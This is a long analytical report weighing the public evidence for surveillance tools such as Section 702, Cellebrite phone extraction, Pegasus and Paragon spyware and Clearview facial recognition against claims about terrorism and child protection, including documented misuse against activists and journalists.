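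Germany provided a rough test of whether this helped when its constitutional court struck down the national version of the law in March 2010. The justice ministry asked the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law to study how this had affected police work. The researchers found no sign that a lack of stored data had lowered clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes for which the police identify a suspect. Switzerland had required companies to store such records for years, and its police did not solve systematically more crimes than Germany's. However, investigators told the researchers about individual cases that had stalled because the data was gone.

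Both findings can be true, since a few stalled cases would barely change a clearance rate based on millions of recorded crimes. Terrorism is also far too rare to move a national clearance rate, so the study provides almost no evidence about it. The study is better evidence against the broader claim that storing everyone's records makes a large difference to ordinary policing.

The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in April 2014. The judges accepted that stored records could help investigate serious crime. But they objected that the directive covered almost everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime, and set too few limits on who could see the data.

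### Section 702

The board thought much better of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the other programme behind the claim about 54 plots. It lets agencies target foreigners abroad and make American companies hand over the targets' calls, emails and other messages, without a separate court order for each person. In a second report, in July 2014, the board counted about 30 cases in which this surveillance had first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot. The programme also collected the emails that exposed Zazi.

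The phone records were not involved in 42 of the 54 events. Officials presented the two programmes together, so the phone records got some of the credit for what Section 702 had done. Section 702 probably did better because it starts with people analysts already have a reason to watch, and collects what they write as well as whom they contact.

Section 702 has always covered foreign intelligence in general, not only terrorism, and the 349,823 targets that the government estimated for 2025 include people of interest for many other reasons. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws at least partly on Section 702. That figure shows how heavily officials rely on the programme, but not how many attacks it stops or what they would know without it.

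The main dispute is about Americans who communicate with the targets. The NSA collects their messages too, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Congress had tightened the rules with 56 changes in 2024. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* reports that supporters and critics cannot agree on what the numbers show. A fall of more than 90 per cent could mean that the FBI had been making many unnecessary searches, or that it is now missing information it needs. Settling the question would require a record of what the searches led to.

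Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after Congress passed two short extensions in April and then failed to renew it. Surveillance continues because court orders issued before the expiry remain valid until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. In March, the court reportedly approved the current arrangements for a year, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the last day as 17 March 2027.

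In November the heads of US intelligence and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger the lives of Americans at home and troops abroad. Some supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that waiting would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Opponents want a full debate and a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. As of mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the law in the defence bill. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after the current orders expire, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

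## What are phone-cracking tools used for?

Police use phone-cracking tools to investigate almost every kind of crime, from murder and child abuse to shoplifting and graffiti. The public debate has mostly been about a much smaller number of terrorists' phones that police could not open. The most famous was an iPhone used by Syed Rizwan Farook, one of two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, on 2 December 2015.

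### The San Bernardino iPhone

The FBI seized Farook's phone the next day and had a warrant to search it, but did not have the passcode. Guessing was slow and risky, because the phone imposed delays after wrong guesses and could erase its data after ten. On 16 February 2016 the government obtained a court order requiring Apple to help. Apple would have had to write software that switched off both protections, so that a computer could try one passcode after another. Apple asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that such software would put other people's iPhones at risk once it existed.

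The court never ruled on the dispute. On 21 March the government reported that an outside company had shown the FBI a possible way in, and a week later it said that the FBI had the data. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018) that the phone held only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot. Investigators could not have known that in advance, and after a massacre it is worth checking a phone for evidence of accomplices. But they checked it without the software they had told the court only Apple could provide.

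Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, later worried that colleagues had known how to open the phone and kept quiet while she and the director, James Comey, told Congress that the FBI could not do it. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), found that nobody had hidden a working method and that the testimony was accurate when given, but that the FBI had not searched thoroughly before going to court. The head of one FBI unit knew of a company almost 90 per cent of the way to a method for that model of phone, but he started asking companies for help only after a meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. The unit trying to open the phone had never asked its partners to check with outside companies.

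Hess described the phone as the "poster child" case for the FBI's wider campaign about encryption. The head of the unit that had failed to open it admitted that he was frustrated when the company succeeded, because the case against Apple could not continue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018) took the report as support for its suspicion that the FBI cared more about a legal precedent than about this phone. That is a fair reading of the unit head's behaviour, but it fits the FBI as a whole less well, since Hess had pressed her staff to ask everyone for a solution, and the FBI used the company's method even though that ended the case.

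### The 7,775 locked phones

In January 2018 the FBI's new director, Christopher Wray, continued the bureau's campaign with a speech saying that in one year it had been unable to get into 7,775 devices it had legal authority to search. The ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones* quotes him as saying that each device was tied to "a specific victim, a specific threat".

Four months later the FBI admitted that the figure was wrong. It had drawn on three separate databases and counted the same phones repeatedly, according to MacRumors' *FBI 'Grossly Inflated' Statistics on Investigations Stymied by Encrypted Smartphones* (2018). The Washington Post reported that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, with one internal estimate near 1,200. Wray's figure was therefore probably about four to eight times the real number. The FBI had been citing it for seven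 months, according to Meyer (2018) in *The FBI Said Phone Encryption Was Stymying It in Almost 8,000 Cases*.

Neither the wrong figure nor the corrected one showed how many investigations had failed because of a locked phone, though even 1,200 locked phones could include evidence of some terrible crimes. Denning and Baugh had asked agencies to record the number of failed investigations two decades earlier.

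### What an extraction copies

Police forces across the United States were opening phones in large numbers while officials talked about the ones they could not open. *Mass Extraction* (Koepke, Weil and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Washington civil society group Upturn, describes how the tools work. Companies such as the Israeli firm Cellebrite sell software that lets the examiner choose a type of extraction. A "logical" extraction copies roughly what the owner would see when using the phone. A "file system" extraction adds the internal databases that apps normally hide. A "physical" extraction copies the phone's storage bit by bit, which can include things the owner has deleted.

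At the time of the study, Cellebrite's tools could interpret data from at least 181 Android apps and 148 iPhone apps, including dating apps, maps and encrypted messengers. Some tools also copy the login details saved on the phone and use them to download data from the owner's online accounts. Police can then get years of emails or location history that were never stored on the phone.

How much phone-cracking tools can get from a locked phone depends partly on whether anyone has unlocked it since it was last switched on. Before that first unlocking, much of the data is encrypted and generally unreadable without the passcode. Afterwards the phone is easier to attack even when its screen is locked, for example through a flaw in the code that handles its charging port. The Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril* notes that since late 2024 Apple has made iPhones restart themselves after three days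 without use, which returns them to the safer state. Phone makers and phone-cracking companies are constantly trying to outdo each other, so a count of locked phones can go out of date quickly.

Examiners copy a phone in much the same way whatever the crime. They then search the copy by keyword, date, place or type of image, looking for a suspect's movements in a murder case or messages about selling stolen clothes in a shoplifting case. The software lets examiners limit what they copy, but it also has a convenient option to select everything. In 2020 a standard Cellebrite device cost about $10,000 plus an annual fee of $3,000 to $4,000. Once a department has bought one, opening another phone often adds little expense beyond the examiner's time, so the department has no financial reason to save the device for murders.

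### Operation Find Them All

Cellebrite emphasises cases involving missing and abused children. In January 2024 it launched a campaign with three American organisations. Cellebrite's *Operation Find Them All* (2024) describes the campaign as a way to speed up investigations of online crimes against children. The partners are the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of suspected abuse material from internet companies; The Exodus Road, a charity that helps police forces fight human trafficking; and Raven, a lobby group. Cellebrite's website for the campaign lists four aims: to find the children, find the people who fund the abuse, find the people who commit it, and remove the images from the internet.

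Cellebrite gave money to all three partners. It also gave NCMEC and The Exodus Road free use of Pathfinder, which uses AI to analyse evidence, and Smart Search, which helps investigators search open sources online. Neither product is the phone-cracking tool the company is best known for. Raven lobbies for more police funding, and police could spend some of it on products like Cellebrite's. That gives the company a commercial interest in the campaign, though the police may well need the money.

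As part of the campaign, Cellebrite added NCMEC's list of digital fingerprints to its main forensic product, Inseyets, in June 2025. The list covers about 10 million files that internet companies had reported and reviewers had confirmed as apparent CSAM. When an examiner copies a suspect's phone, the software can now immediately identify any of those files on it.

Child protection is only part of Cellebrite's business. In an email to the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, Cellebrite's chief marketing officer listed the company's customers as public safety, defence, intelligence, law enforcement and business organisations. In *Response Requested*, Gee (2026) said the company supports "nearly 3 million" legally sanctioned investigations a year, but did not say how many involved children.

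### What the police logs show

Koepke and colleagues at Upturn sent more than 110 public records requests to American police forces and prosecutors to find out who had the tools and how they used them. They identified more than 2,000 agencies that had bought extraction tools, in all 50 states, including the 50 largest police departments and agencies in small towns. Only 44 agencies released records of use, which covered at least 50,000 extractions between 2015 and 2019. The researchers concluded that the national total since 2015 must be in the hundreds of thousands.

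The logs included murder and CSAM cases, and in some places serious crimes like these were the most common. They also included shoplifting, graffiti, marijuana possession, car crashes, petty theft and public drunkenness. In Dallas, murder was the most common offence, followed by drug offences. In Suffolk County, New York, drug cases made up 20 per cent of the phones examined in 2018, while in the Colorado State Patrol's log they were the vast majority. In one case, officers arrested five people after a suspected theft from a sports shop and asked to search four phones, partly to identify regular customers who allegedly bought stolen clothes from the group. In another case, officers wanted to search phones after a $70 dispute at a McDonald's.

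Some of these searches may have been reasonable. Messages about regular buyers would suggest an organised business rather than a single theft, and a driver's phone may show whether the driver was texting before a crash. Consent is a bigger concern, because people who give it may not realise that they are agreeing to let the police copy everything. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, but they do not need one if the owner consents. Of 1,583 extractions by the sheriff's office in Harris County, Texas, only 47 per cent relied on a warrant. The rest were of phones whose owners had consented, abandoned them or died.

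The aim of fighting serious crimes also helped police fund the tools and get them approved. A federal programme to combat internet crimes against children gave grants that departments in Arizona, Las Vegas, Dallas and elsewhere spent on phone extraction. Dallas may have used its grant-funded tools only for child abuse cases, so the many murders and drug offences in its log do not prove function creep. In Rochester, New York, the police chief told the city council that GrayKey, a phone-cracking device, would be used only for "the most violent crimes". When a council member asked about minor drug offences, the chief replied that a judge would never allow it for a marijuana violation. The council approved the device unanimously, although Upturn had found that officers elsewhere asked to search two phones after an undercover purchase of $220 worth of marijuana.

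Upturn wants the police to stop using these tools, and the 44 agencies were not a random sample. New York, Chicago and several other large cities refused its requests or did not reply. But the logs came from the police themselves and are good evidence that the tools have many everyday uses, though they can't be used to estimate what share of national use is for child protection. Cellebrite's figure of nearly 3 million a year is much newer, but it is the number of investigations worldwide, not phones, and comes from one company's marketing chief, so it can't be used to measure how American use has changed since 2019.

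### Activists' phones

In some countries the police have also used Cellebrite's tools on critics of the government. Kenyan police arrested Boniface Mwangi, an activist who plans to run for president, in July 2025 and said they would charge him under terrorism laws over his role in protests. After widespread condemnation they charged him with firearms offences instead. When they returned his Samsung phone in September, it no longer needed a password, although Mwangi says he never gave them his. The Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) reports traces of Cellebrite's software on the phone from 20 and 21 July, while the police had it. The Citizen Lab accepts that the technology has legitimate uses, but argues that agencies with little accountability are likely to abuse it.

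In Jordan, the Citizen Lab found similar traces on four phones belonging to activists and human rights defenders. It also obtained court records of three more cases in which police tried to use Cellebrite's tools. In two of them, the examiners reported that they could not get into the phones. All seven people had come to the authorities' attention between late 2023 and mid-2025, during protests in support of Palestinians in Gaza. In the third court case, the police only needed to know whether a particular Facebook account had been used on a young activist's phone. They copied all the data they could get from the phone and found no trace of the account.

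Serbian police and intelligence used Cellebrite's tools to open the phones of journalists and activists, and in some cases then installed spyware on them, according to Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024). After investigating, Cellebrite announced in February 2025 that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products. In *Serbia* (2025), Amnesty welcomed this as a first step and called for better checks before Cellebrite supplied anyone in Serbia again. Three days after the announcement, Amnesty reported another case, involving a student activist whom police had held after he tried to attend a ruling-party rally.

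The Russian case shows that a customer can keep using phone-cracking tools after the seller cancels its contracts. Cellebrite cancelled its Russian contracts in March 2021. That May, Russian security agents took the opposition activist Andrey Pivovarov off a plane in St Petersburg, and in June examiners used Cellebrite's tools to copy his iPhone. The Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* found traces of the extraction on the phone, and a report by Russia's interior ministry names the products. The examiners searched the copy for political topics and the names of other opposition figures. A court later sentenced Pivovarov to four years in prison for running an "undesirable" organisation.

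Gee replied that any use in Russia after March 2021 was unauthorised, and that old equipment soon stops working on newer phones. The second point is plausible, but it did not help Pivovarov, because police arrested him less than three months after the cancellation and his phone was then a recent model. Cellebrite's older systems could work offline, which made them hard to switch off remotely. The company says it is moving customers to subscriptions, and that devices will stop working when the subscription expires.

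Gee also asked why the Citizen Lab had not investigated Magnet Forensics, a Canadian competitor, and whether it was biased against Israeli companies. If researchers do look mainly at Cellebrite, the lack of findings about its rivals does not mean that their customers behave any better. But the question is no reason to doubt evidence that a Russian ministry's own paperwork confirms. Gee's claim that Cellebrite's tools are not spyware is stronger, since police must physically have the phone to use them.

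Cellebrite's main defence is that its tools are for lawful investigations. That offers little protection where the law punishes criticism, as in Russia, or in Jordan, where one of the seven people was fined for posts about Arab countries' policies towards Israel. Cellebrite has at times gone further than the law required. According to the Citizen Lab, it has ended contracts in Bangladesh, Belarus, China, Hong Kong, Russia and Serbia, but apparently not in Jordan or Kenya. When the Citizen Lab asked about Jordan, Cellebrite pointed to its ethics committee and said it does not comment on specific cases. It did not reply when the Business and Human Rights Centre asked about Mwangi (*Cellebrite (part of Sun Corporation) has not responded*).

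Police in democracies copy activists' phones too. In 2025 police in Manchester, England, arrested a woman over alleged pro-Palestinian activism and took her devices. Six months later they told her they would take no further action. Kishtwari (2026), in *Revealed*, reports that Signal messages the woman had long since deleted appeared in another activist's evidence file. The police used the private messages of someone they had decided not to pursue, though they may have good reasons to investigate protesters who break the law.

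This evidence doesn't show how common such uses are. Researchers find abuse by examining the phones of activists who come to them for help, and those phones aren't a representative sample. The Citizen Lab says it knows of dozens more cases in Jordan, but even hundreds would be a tiny fraction of 3 million investigations. Such cases could still do great harm, because one phone can expose a whole political movement.

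### How much does extraction protect children?

Phone extraction is probably most useful in child exploitation cases. Someone who shares abuse images by phone leaves much of the evidence on it, and the child may be the only witness. In Cellebrite's *Accelerating Child Exploitation Investigations* (2025), Ben Morrison, who commands Washington state's task force on internet crimes against children, calls digital evidence the "holy grail" of these investigations and says faster tools let investigators get to more cases. His counterpart in New Hampshire, Eric Kinsman, says a match with a known image strengthens the legal grounds for an arrest.

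Cellebrite published both statements to promote its product, but they are believable. Matching known files can replace hours of looking through pictures and spares examiners from seeing some of them. False positives are less of a worry on suspects' phones than in a scan of everyone's. A match with a known image proves what the suspect had, but it may not identify a new victim, so investigators still have to look through the unknown images to find a child who is being abused now.

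If phone extraction helps most in child abuse cases, those cases are a poor guide to how much the average extraction helps. Police may learn something useful from a shoplifter's phone, but they will often also have a witness, a video or the stolen goods.

The published evidence on results comes mainly from Cellebrite, which says Operation Find Them All has assisted investigations that helped to rescue hundreds of victims and led to dozens of arrests. On its website, Cellebrite says its 2025 work with The Exodus Road, an anti-trafficking charity, led to 139 arrests and the rescue of 437 survivors. Before the campaign, the charity said it had helped to free nearly 2,500 people and arrest more than 1,200 suspects since 2012, or roughly 200 people and 100 suspects a year. The higher 2025 figures are encouraging, but the charity may also have grown. Some of the 437 may be adults, because the charity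 works against human trafficking in general, and police might have rescued many of the survivors without Cellebrite's help.

A count of extractions is even less informative about how many children were protected. Upturn's study describes a traffic stop that led to a drug case involving eight phones. In other cases, a single phone can lead police to several abused children. Some phones contain nothing relevant, and others only confirm what the police could already prove. In one of the Jordanian cases, officers extracted a phone's data even though, according to court records, they had enough evidence to charge its owner when they first seized it.

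Suppose a police force extracts data from 1,000 phones in a year, and 100 of them belong to people suspected of abusing children. If 30 of those phones each lead the police to a child in danger, and the police would have found 20 of those children just as soon through other evidence, then the extractions made a difference for ten children. That could easily justify buying the phone-cracking device. But the force's log would show 1,000 extractions whether they had made a difference for no children or for all 30. To measure the benefit, the force would have to record what each phone added to the case, and whether it led to a child the police would not have found as soon without it.

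## Who has been targeted with spyware sold to catch terrorists and paedophiles?

Governments have used commercial spyware on journalists, activists, lawyers, opposition politicians and foreign officials, as well as on suspected terrorists and criminals. Nobody outside the industry and its customers knows what share of targets belong to each group, even for Pegasus, the most closely studied product. Its maker, the Israeli company NSO Group, says it sells only to governments. Unlike phone-cracking tools, Pegasus infects phones remotely. Early customers sent targets text messages with a malicious link, but later versions could infect a phone without the target clicking anything.

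### What NSO says Pegasus is for

In May 2019 the investment firm behind NSO wrote that NSO's technology was "essential" for dealing with terrorism, "paedophile rings", human trafficking and drug cartels (Novalpina (2019)). The same year NSO told David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, that its Pegasus spyware was meant to stop terrorism, large-scale drug trafficking, "pedophile networks" and other serious crimes, according to a letter quoted in The Record's *Government and military officials fair targets of Pegasus spyware in all cases*. NSO added that its contracts required customers to use Pegasus to investigate and prevent crime and terrorism. Kaye wanted governments to stop all sales of surveillance tools until they had rules to protect human rights, as the United Nations' *UN expert calls for immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use* (2019) reports.

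In an undated statement, NSO Group said its product had given early warning of several terrorist attacks and reunited abducted children with their families, but it did not name any of the attacks or children. By July 2021 it was saying that governments used its technologies "every day" to break up paedophile rings and find kidnapped children, and that it was on a "life-saving mission". OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds* collects these statements.

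NSO's first transparency report, published in June 2021, did not support such claims with figures for how many targets were terrorists, kidnappers or anyone else. In it, NSO described Pegasus as "not a mass surveillance technology" and said it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse. In January 2026 TechCrunch reported that the latest edition no longer included figures on customers the company had rejected, suspended or cut off.

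### Officials and opposition politicians

NSO described its targets differently in a June 2024 court filing. WhatsApp was suing it over an attack on about 1,400 users. The Citizen Lab had sorted some of them into senior officials, whom it called VIPs, and members of civil society. By NSO's count, 93 of the VIPs were high-ranking government or military officials, and its lawyers wrote that "all the VIPs are legitimate intelligence targets."

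Kaye told The Record that this claim was much broader than the one in the 2019 letter, because it made some people fair targets for the jobs they held, with no link to a crime. Kaye was right. Governments have always spied on each other's generals and ministers, and many people would accept that they should, but that kind of spying has nothing to do with paedophile networks.

NSO said public sources alone tied a quarter of the VIPs to criminals or terrorists, according to Cyber Daily's *Spyware maker NSO Group claims politicians are ‘legitimate’ spying targets* (2024). It also argued that senior opposition politicians belonged on the VIP list, and asked whether anyone would call Mitch McConnell, then the Republican minority leader in the US Senate, a member of "civil society". That is a reasonable objection to calling such politicians "civil society", but it does not justify letting a government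 hack its opponents' phones.

The filing was a lawyer's argument for obtaining more documents from the Citizen Lab, so it may not describe what NSO's contracts allow. In the same month, a spokesperson still said that customers used the technology daily "to prevent crime and terror attacks".

### The list of 50,000 numbers

The largest set of evidence about possible targets came out in July 2021, after 17 news organisations led by the French non-profit Forbidden Stories obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. In their investigation, the Pegasus Project, they concluded that NSO's customers in at least ten countries had selected these numbers for surveillance. According to *The rise and fall of NSO Group* (Travère, 2021), the list included at least 180 journalists and 85 human rights defenders. Mexican agencies had selected more than 15,000 numbers, including those of the wife, brothers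 and cardiologist of Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who later became president.

A number on the list did not prove that anyone had hacked the phone, or even tried to. NSO said the list might have come from HLR lookups, which are routine queries about a phone number on a mobile network, and that Pegasus had far fewer than 50,000 targets. But its explanations were inconsistent. Its lawyers first suggested that the numbers might belong to a larger list that NSO's customers had used "for other purposes", but a few days later a spokesperson said the numbers "are not related to NSO Group".

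Amnesty International's technical team examined 67 phones whose numbers were on the list. The Washington Post, one of the partners, reported that 23 had been infected and 14 showed signs of an attempted infection. Tests on the other 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone. These results would be very unlikely if the list were unrelated to Pegasus. They cannot show what happened to the other numbers, because the 67 phones belonged to people whom reporters could identify and who agreed to hand them over.

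The Citizen Lab reviewed Amnesty's method and found it sound, though NSO dismissed the work as "speculative and baseless assumptions". There was already other evidence of misuse. Amnesty International (2019) had documented a Pegasus attack on one of its own staff the year before. In 2016 the Citizen Lab had traced a suspicious text message sent to Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, back to NSO. Carmen Aristegui, a journalist who investigated corruption in Mexico, received similar messages, and her 16-year-old son was also targeted.

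NSO's strongest denials concern Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in Istanbul in October 2018. The company said its technology was "not associated in any way" with the murder and had not been used on Khashoggi or the relatives whom reporters asked about. Amnesty's examination found that someone had hacked the phone of Khashoggi's fiancée, Hatice Cengiz, a few days after the murder. If NSO meant to include Cengiz among the relatives, the finding contradicts that part of its denial, but a hack after the murder cannot have helped the killers plan it. NSO made a similar point about Cecilio Pineda, a Mexican journalist whose number a customer had selected a month before gunmen shot him. The gunmen could have found him in other ways, and nobody has shown that they used Pegasus.

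NSO's chief executive, Shalev Hulio, was less dismissive than the company's lawyers. He told The Washington Post that most of the allegations were untrue but some would probably prove true, and that NSO had ended contracts with two customers in the past year over human rights concerns.

### The European Parliament's inquiry

The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in 2022, after reports that EU governments were among NSO's customers. NSO told the committee that it had sold to 14 EU countries and had since ended its contracts with two. The committee concluded that the governments of Poland and Hungary had used Pegasus against critics and political opponents as part of a wider system of control. It also looked at Spain, where the Citizen Lab had found that at least 63 Catalan officials and activists were targets. Spain's intelligence chief told a parliamentary committee that a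 judge had approved the surveillance of 18 people. The judge's reasons are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether that surveillance was justified.

In 2023 the Parliament called for stronger safeguards, a fund for victims' legal costs and free technical help. According to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026), none of this has happened. Victims have had more success in Greece, where a court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the maker of a rival spyware called Predator, in February 2026. One of Predator's targets, the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, had waited almost five years for a ruling.

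### The WhatsApp case

WhatsApp discovered in 2019 that someone was using its calling system to install Pegasus, and sued NSO that October. It accused NSO of breaking federal and state hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service in the lawsuit, which the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) summarises. In late 2024 a federal judge in California, Phyllis Hamilton, ruled for WhatsApp. A jury set the damages in 2025, including a punitive award of $167 million. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that Hamilton found the award excessive that October and cut it to about $4 million, but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users.

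The case was about how NSO got into the phones, and it never settled who deserved to be a target. Before the damages trial, the judge barred NSO from suggesting that the WhatsApp users were criminals. But the evidence raised doubts about NSO's usual defence that it does not operate the systems it sells. In documents that the court unsealed in November 2024, WhatsApp cited testimony that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. NSO replied that only its clients operate Pegasus.

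NSO has appealed against the liability ruling, the damages and the injunction. It had told the judge that losing access to WhatsApp could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, accused NSO of breaking the injunction by sending people malicious links, and asked Hamilton to hold it in contempt. Meta's investigator had found 23 accounts with technical signs it associated with NSO, but Meta would not explain them in detail because spyware makers could use the explanation to avoid detection. Hamilton refused the request on 16 October, writing that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (Smalley (2026), *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). The refusal does not clear NSO of the accusation, and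 the injunction remains in force while the appeal is pending.

### NSO's American owners

NSO has had several owners since it was founded in 2010. The American firm Francisco Partners bought it for $120 million in 2014, and the founders and Novalpina took over in 2019. The US government put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, saying foreign governments had used its spyware "to maliciously target" officials, journalists, activists and others.

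In autumn 2025 NSO announced that American investors had acquired it, and soon afterwards David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, became its chairman. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) says the current status of the purchase is unclear. The FBI tested Pegasus in 2020 and 2021, and NSO has told a court that it is "reasonably foreseeable" that an American agency will use the spyware.

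### Paragon in Italy

Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel in 2019, presented itself as the ethical alternative to NSO. It said it sold its spyware, Graphite, only to governments of countries that had passed its checks on democracy and human rights. Graphite reportedly reads the messaging apps on a phone without taking over the whole device, according to Citizen Lab's *Paragon's Spyware* (2025).

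In January 2025 WhatsApp revealed that someone had used Graphite to target about 90 of its users in various countries. One was Francesco Cancellato, an Italian editor who had published an investigation into young party activists giving fascist salutes. According to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026), the Citizen Lab and Italian prosecutors have since confirmed that the targets included journalists and activists in Italy.

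In June 2025, the Italian parliament's intelligence committee found that the intelligence services had lawfully monitored activists from a group that rescues migrants at sea, but it found no evidence that they had spied on Cancellato. Paragon said it ended its Italian contracts because the authorities had declined its help in checking whether anyone had used the tool on a journalist. Cutting off a democratic customer was costly and counts in the company's favour. But the targeting came to light because WhatsApp detected it, which suggests that Paragon's own safeguards had not.

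### Spyware for US immigration enforcement

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024. The Biden administration soon paused it to check whether it complied with an order restricting commercial spyware. The Trump administration revived it in August 2025, and ICE closed it out in January 2026. The Department of Homeland Security says ICE now has "no relationship" with Paragon or the company that bought it, but will not say whether ICE can still use Paragon's tools.

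In April 2026 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved a spyware tool, which he did not name. He cited the "unprecedented lethality of fentanyl" and the use of encrypted messaging by foreign terrorist organisations (Michigan Public, 2026). The government has put drug cartels on its list of such organisations, so the word "terrorist" now covers a great deal of drug smuggling.

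The department gave NPR another purpose in May, saying that ICE was using "all lawful tools" to remove "dangerous criminal illegal aliens". A contract document described in 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* also mentions enforcing immigration and customs laws, but Paragon wrote that sentence and may only have been describing what the agency does in general.

No public record shows that ICE has used Graphite on anyone. In a July letter published by the Senate's homeland security committee, HSGAC (2026), Senator Gary Peters asked how many times ICE had used it, on what kinds of people and why. Committee staff had been asking for information since December 2025 without getting a substantive answer.

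### Who vouches for the successes?

Pegasus's best-known success is the capture of the Mexican drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. Hulio discussed it on the American programme *60 Minutes* in 2019. The claim does not rest on the company's word alone, because The New York Times Magazine reported in January 2022 that Pegasus had helped the Mexican authorities catch him. It is harder to judge how much difference Pegasus made, because American agents were also intercepting messages between Guzmán's aides before his arrest in 2014.

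The same article said that European investigators had used Pegasus to stop terrorist plots, fight organised crime and, in one case, break up a child-abuse ring, identifying dozens of suspects in more than 40 countries. If that is accurate, Pegasus has done what NSO promised Kaye. Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti, who wrote the article, also reported extensively on misuse of Pegasus, so they had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But they did not name the ring or the police force, which makes it impossible to check what the spyware contributed.

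There is less evidence that spyware has helped in kidnapping cases. NSO says it has helped to bring abducted children home, but gives no details. After Hamas took hostages from Israel in October 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Israeli security services had asked NSO and other spyware companies to help find them. This use is plausible because a hostage's phone may lead to the captors, but Bloomberg did not report that the spyware had located anyone.

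These accounts make it likely that Pegasus has helped solve some very serious crimes. An agency that has caught a terrorist with spyware has good reason to keep quiet, because publicity would warn other suspects and might help Apple or Google find and fix the security flaw. The lack of public detail is therefore weak evidence against the claims. It also lets NSO claim almost any number of rescues with little risk of being contradicted.

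### Why nobody knows the ratio

As with phone extraction, researchers mainly see the phones of people who come to them for help, and those are mostly journalists, activists and politicians. Even if 99 per cent of Pegasus targets were murderers, nearly all the infections researchers confirmed would still be on the phones of people like Aristegui and Mansoor. But researchers must also miss many abuses, because they examine only a small fraction of the phones that might be infected, and infections can leave few traces.

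NSO could not easily supply the ratio either if, as it says, it has no insight into its customers' "specific intelligence activities". Customers may tell it about a rescue, but they are unlikely to report hacking a newspaper editor. The company's knowledge is therefore biased towards successes, just as the researchers' is biased towards abuses. NSO can demand a customer's records only when it is investigating a complaint.

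Hulio said in July 2021 that NSO had about 45 customers, with an average of 100 targets a year each. That would be about 4,500 targets a year, far more than the number of infections researchers have confirmed. These two numbers don't give the rate of abuse, because nobody has examined most of the 4,500 phones.

The 1,400 WhatsApp users are the closest thing to a fair sample, because WhatsApp found them through its own systems instead of waiting for worried people to come forward. The Citizen Lab, which helped WhatsApp contact victims, counted more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists among them, or at least 7 per cent. Another 93, or nearly 7 per cent, were officials by NSO's count. Most of the other 1,200 or so have not been publicly identified. They may include hundreds of drug traffickers and terrorists, or activists whom the researchers did not recognise. The attack also lasted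 only a few weeks and used only one app. Even the minimum of 7 per cent is too high for one or two rogue officers to have been responsible for all the abuse, though most of the targets may still have been genuine suspects.

About 90 WhatsApp users in total were targeted with Graphite, and only some of them have been identified as journalists or activists. Peters's letter makes the abuse look worse than the evidence shows by saying that the spyware was used to target "over 90 journalists and members of civil society".

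A government could produce a real count for its own country. In April 2024 Poland's new justice minister, Adam Bodnar, told parliament that three Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. That total doesn't show the ratio of criminal suspects to opponents of the previous government, because it includes both. Investigators with access to the files could review all 578 cases, as the American oversight board did with the 12 phone records cases, and record why the agency chose each person, what a judge was told, and whether the spyware produced evidence the police could not have got another way.

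## What were police facial recognition searches used for?

Police have used facial recognition to identify abused children and people suspected of shootings, but also petty thieves, protesters and people who may be in the country illegally. Few forces have published a count of their searches by purpose, so nobody knows what share of them protects children. The best-documented seller, the New York company Clearview AI, originally had quite different customers in mind, but its chief executive said in 2023 that its mission was to protect children.

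### Clearview's first customers

Older police systems compared a suspect's photo with pictures the authorities already held, such as mug shots. Clearview copied photos from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and other websites without asking the people in them, and by early 2020 it claimed to have more than 3 billion. By 2023 it had more than 30 billion, according to The Marshall Project (2023). An officer uploads a photo, and the software returns similar faces with links to the web pages they came from, which may give a name.

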